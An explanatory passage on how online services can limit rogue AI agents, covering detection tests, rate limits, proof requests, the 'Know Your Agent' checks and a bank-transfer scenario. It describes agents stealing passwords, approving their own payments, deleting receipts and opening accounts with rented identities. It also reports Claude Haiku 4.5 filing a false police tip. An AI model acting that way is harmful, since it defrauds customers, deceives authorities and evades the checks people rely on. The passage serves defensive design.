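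For example, a report might describe a crate that weighed 40 kilograms until somebody removed 15, then include a question about which of several crates is lightest. A script that looks for the word "crate" next to a number would use 40 instead of 25.

Eight language models answered 772 of 800 such questions correctly. Two scripts got 21 and 4 right out of 100. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, and their median answering times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

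A rogue agent would pass the test, because it is a language model, and the test doesn't show who runs an agent or why. Xu and Li acknowledge that rogue agents would pass and compare this to people solving CAPTCHAs for spammers. A script could also use a model to answer one question and then carry on without it. The test could still help a service that receives huge amounts of junk, because if every form submission needed a fresh answer, a million submissions would take about 1.6 billion tokens.

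### An article, a new account and a bank transfer

A site can allow an unsigned visitor, slow it down, ask for more proof or refuse it. The right choice depends on the page. Southern reports that most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed went to product and search pages, not to checkouts. But DataDome found that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, so sites can't assume that agents only read pages.

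The table shows some of the honest users that each option could turn away:

| Option | Public article | Account creation | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Slow down | Readers who share an office or VPN address | A class signing up together | Someone who must pay a deposit today |
| Ask for more proof | Readers without an account | People without a phone number, or unwilling to give one | Customers who have lost their phone |
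| Refuse if it looks automated | People whose agents summarise the news | People whose software fills in forms | Customers who rely on assistive software |

A rogue agent does almost no harm by reading one public article, so a publisher can allow unsigned visitors and slow bulk copying. Suppose it limits each network address to 60 pages an hour. One person would rarely reach the limit, but an office of 300 people sharing an address would reach it if each opened a page every five hours. The publisher can set a higher limit for addresses it knows to be shared. An attacker with 1,000 hacked devices, each with its own address, could still copy 60,000 pages an hour. Requiring a login would make that harder but would also turn away readers who arrived from a search and wanted one article.

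**Account creation.** Accounts are more useful to a rogue agent, as the PyPI incident showed. Suppose 10,000 people and 100 rogue agents try to open accounts each day, and the site's detector flags 90% of the agents and 1% of the people. If the site refuses everyone it flags, it stops 90 agents but also turns away 100 people. If it asks them for a phone number instead, and 95 of the 100 people provide one, it loses only five people. But if half of the flagged agents also provide a number, 45 of them open accounts, along with the ten that the detector missed, so the site still has to limit what a new account can do.

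Honest users of VPNs and shared networks often have to pass checks again and again. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare supports, reduces this by giving visitors tokens after they pass a check. A visitor can then present a token at a site without revealing who they are or which other sites they have visited. Privacy Pass doesn't make the check any harder for an agent. If an agent passes once, receives 100 tokens and then misbehaves, nobody can cancel its remaining tokens.

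A single bank transfer request can do serious damage, so a bank should ask for more proof even when a visitor looks like the customer. It could send the payee and amount to the customer's phone for approval, and hold large payments to new payees for a day. It would need a branch or telephone service for customers who can't use the app. Refusing every session that looks automated could shut out a blind customer whose software controls the browser, and it wouldn't stop an agent that imitates a person well.

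A site that refuses unsigned agents will lose more business as more customers use agents. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that sites could once block intermediaries, such as VPNs, and ask people to switch them off, but that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic".

### The Know Your Agent advice

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, advises them to prepare for agents they can't detect. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, argues that a valid login shows only that somebody controls the account, not that a person took the action.

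His advice has two parts. If an agent presents evidence, the service should check it in this order:

1. Is the operator's signature valid?
2. Does the user's permission cover this exact action, and is it still in force?
3. Is the action within the service's own limits?

If all three checks pass, the service carries out the request and sends the user a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

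When a service has no evidence about a visitor, it should limit the action. It can cap spending, ask the person to confirm, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. The same limits apply to people and agents, so the service doesn't have to work out which one is visiting.

The rule "No signature, no entry" works on a channel built for agents, but a rogue agent turned away there can go to the ordinary login page. A service should therefore limit unsigned visitors at least as strictly as signed agents. Otherwise, both rogue agents and honest developers would have a reason not to sign.

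Some of Loosemore's confidence comes from payments, where networks already combine signed instructions with restricted means of payment. He doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints.

### Testing the advice on a rogue agent posing as a person

Suppose Dana's bank follows the advice. She can send up to $100 a day without confirming it. She must approve anything larger on her phone. New payees can receive no more than $2,000 a day in total. The bank sends her a receipt for every transfer.

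A rogue agent steals Dana's password and logs in from another machine, and the bank thinks it is Dana. When the agent tries to send $2,000, the request appears on her phone and she rejects it. The agent can still take $100 a day until she reads a receipt. If that takes three days, she loses $300, and the bank may be able to recover some of it. The limits work well here, even though the bank never finds out that an agent logged in.

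These safeguards work much less well if the agent also controls the device that receives the confirmation. It could then approve its own requests and delete the receipts, and Dana would lose $6,000 in three days. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring her fingerprint on a separate device and sending receipts by a second route. The agent could still try to trick her into approving a payment, as criminals do when they enrol stolen cards.

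If somebody uses a rented identity to open an account for a rogue agent, the confirmations go to the agent or its accomplice, and nobody like Dana will complain about the receipts. The cap still limits each account, but 50 accounts could together move $100,000 a day, for instance to launder stolen money. The bank would have to rely on its identity checks and on spotting links between the accounts.

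Some harmful actions don't involve an account. When Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police, there was no payment to cap and no customer to ask for confirmation. A service like this can have staff review each submission before anyone acts on it, which is how the open-source maintainer stopped the malicious code. Review becomes difficult if agents send far more than staff can read. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Those objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting alone, but staff still had five times as many to handle. The police could reduce false tips by requiring a login, but then witnesses who were afraid to give their names couldn't use the form.
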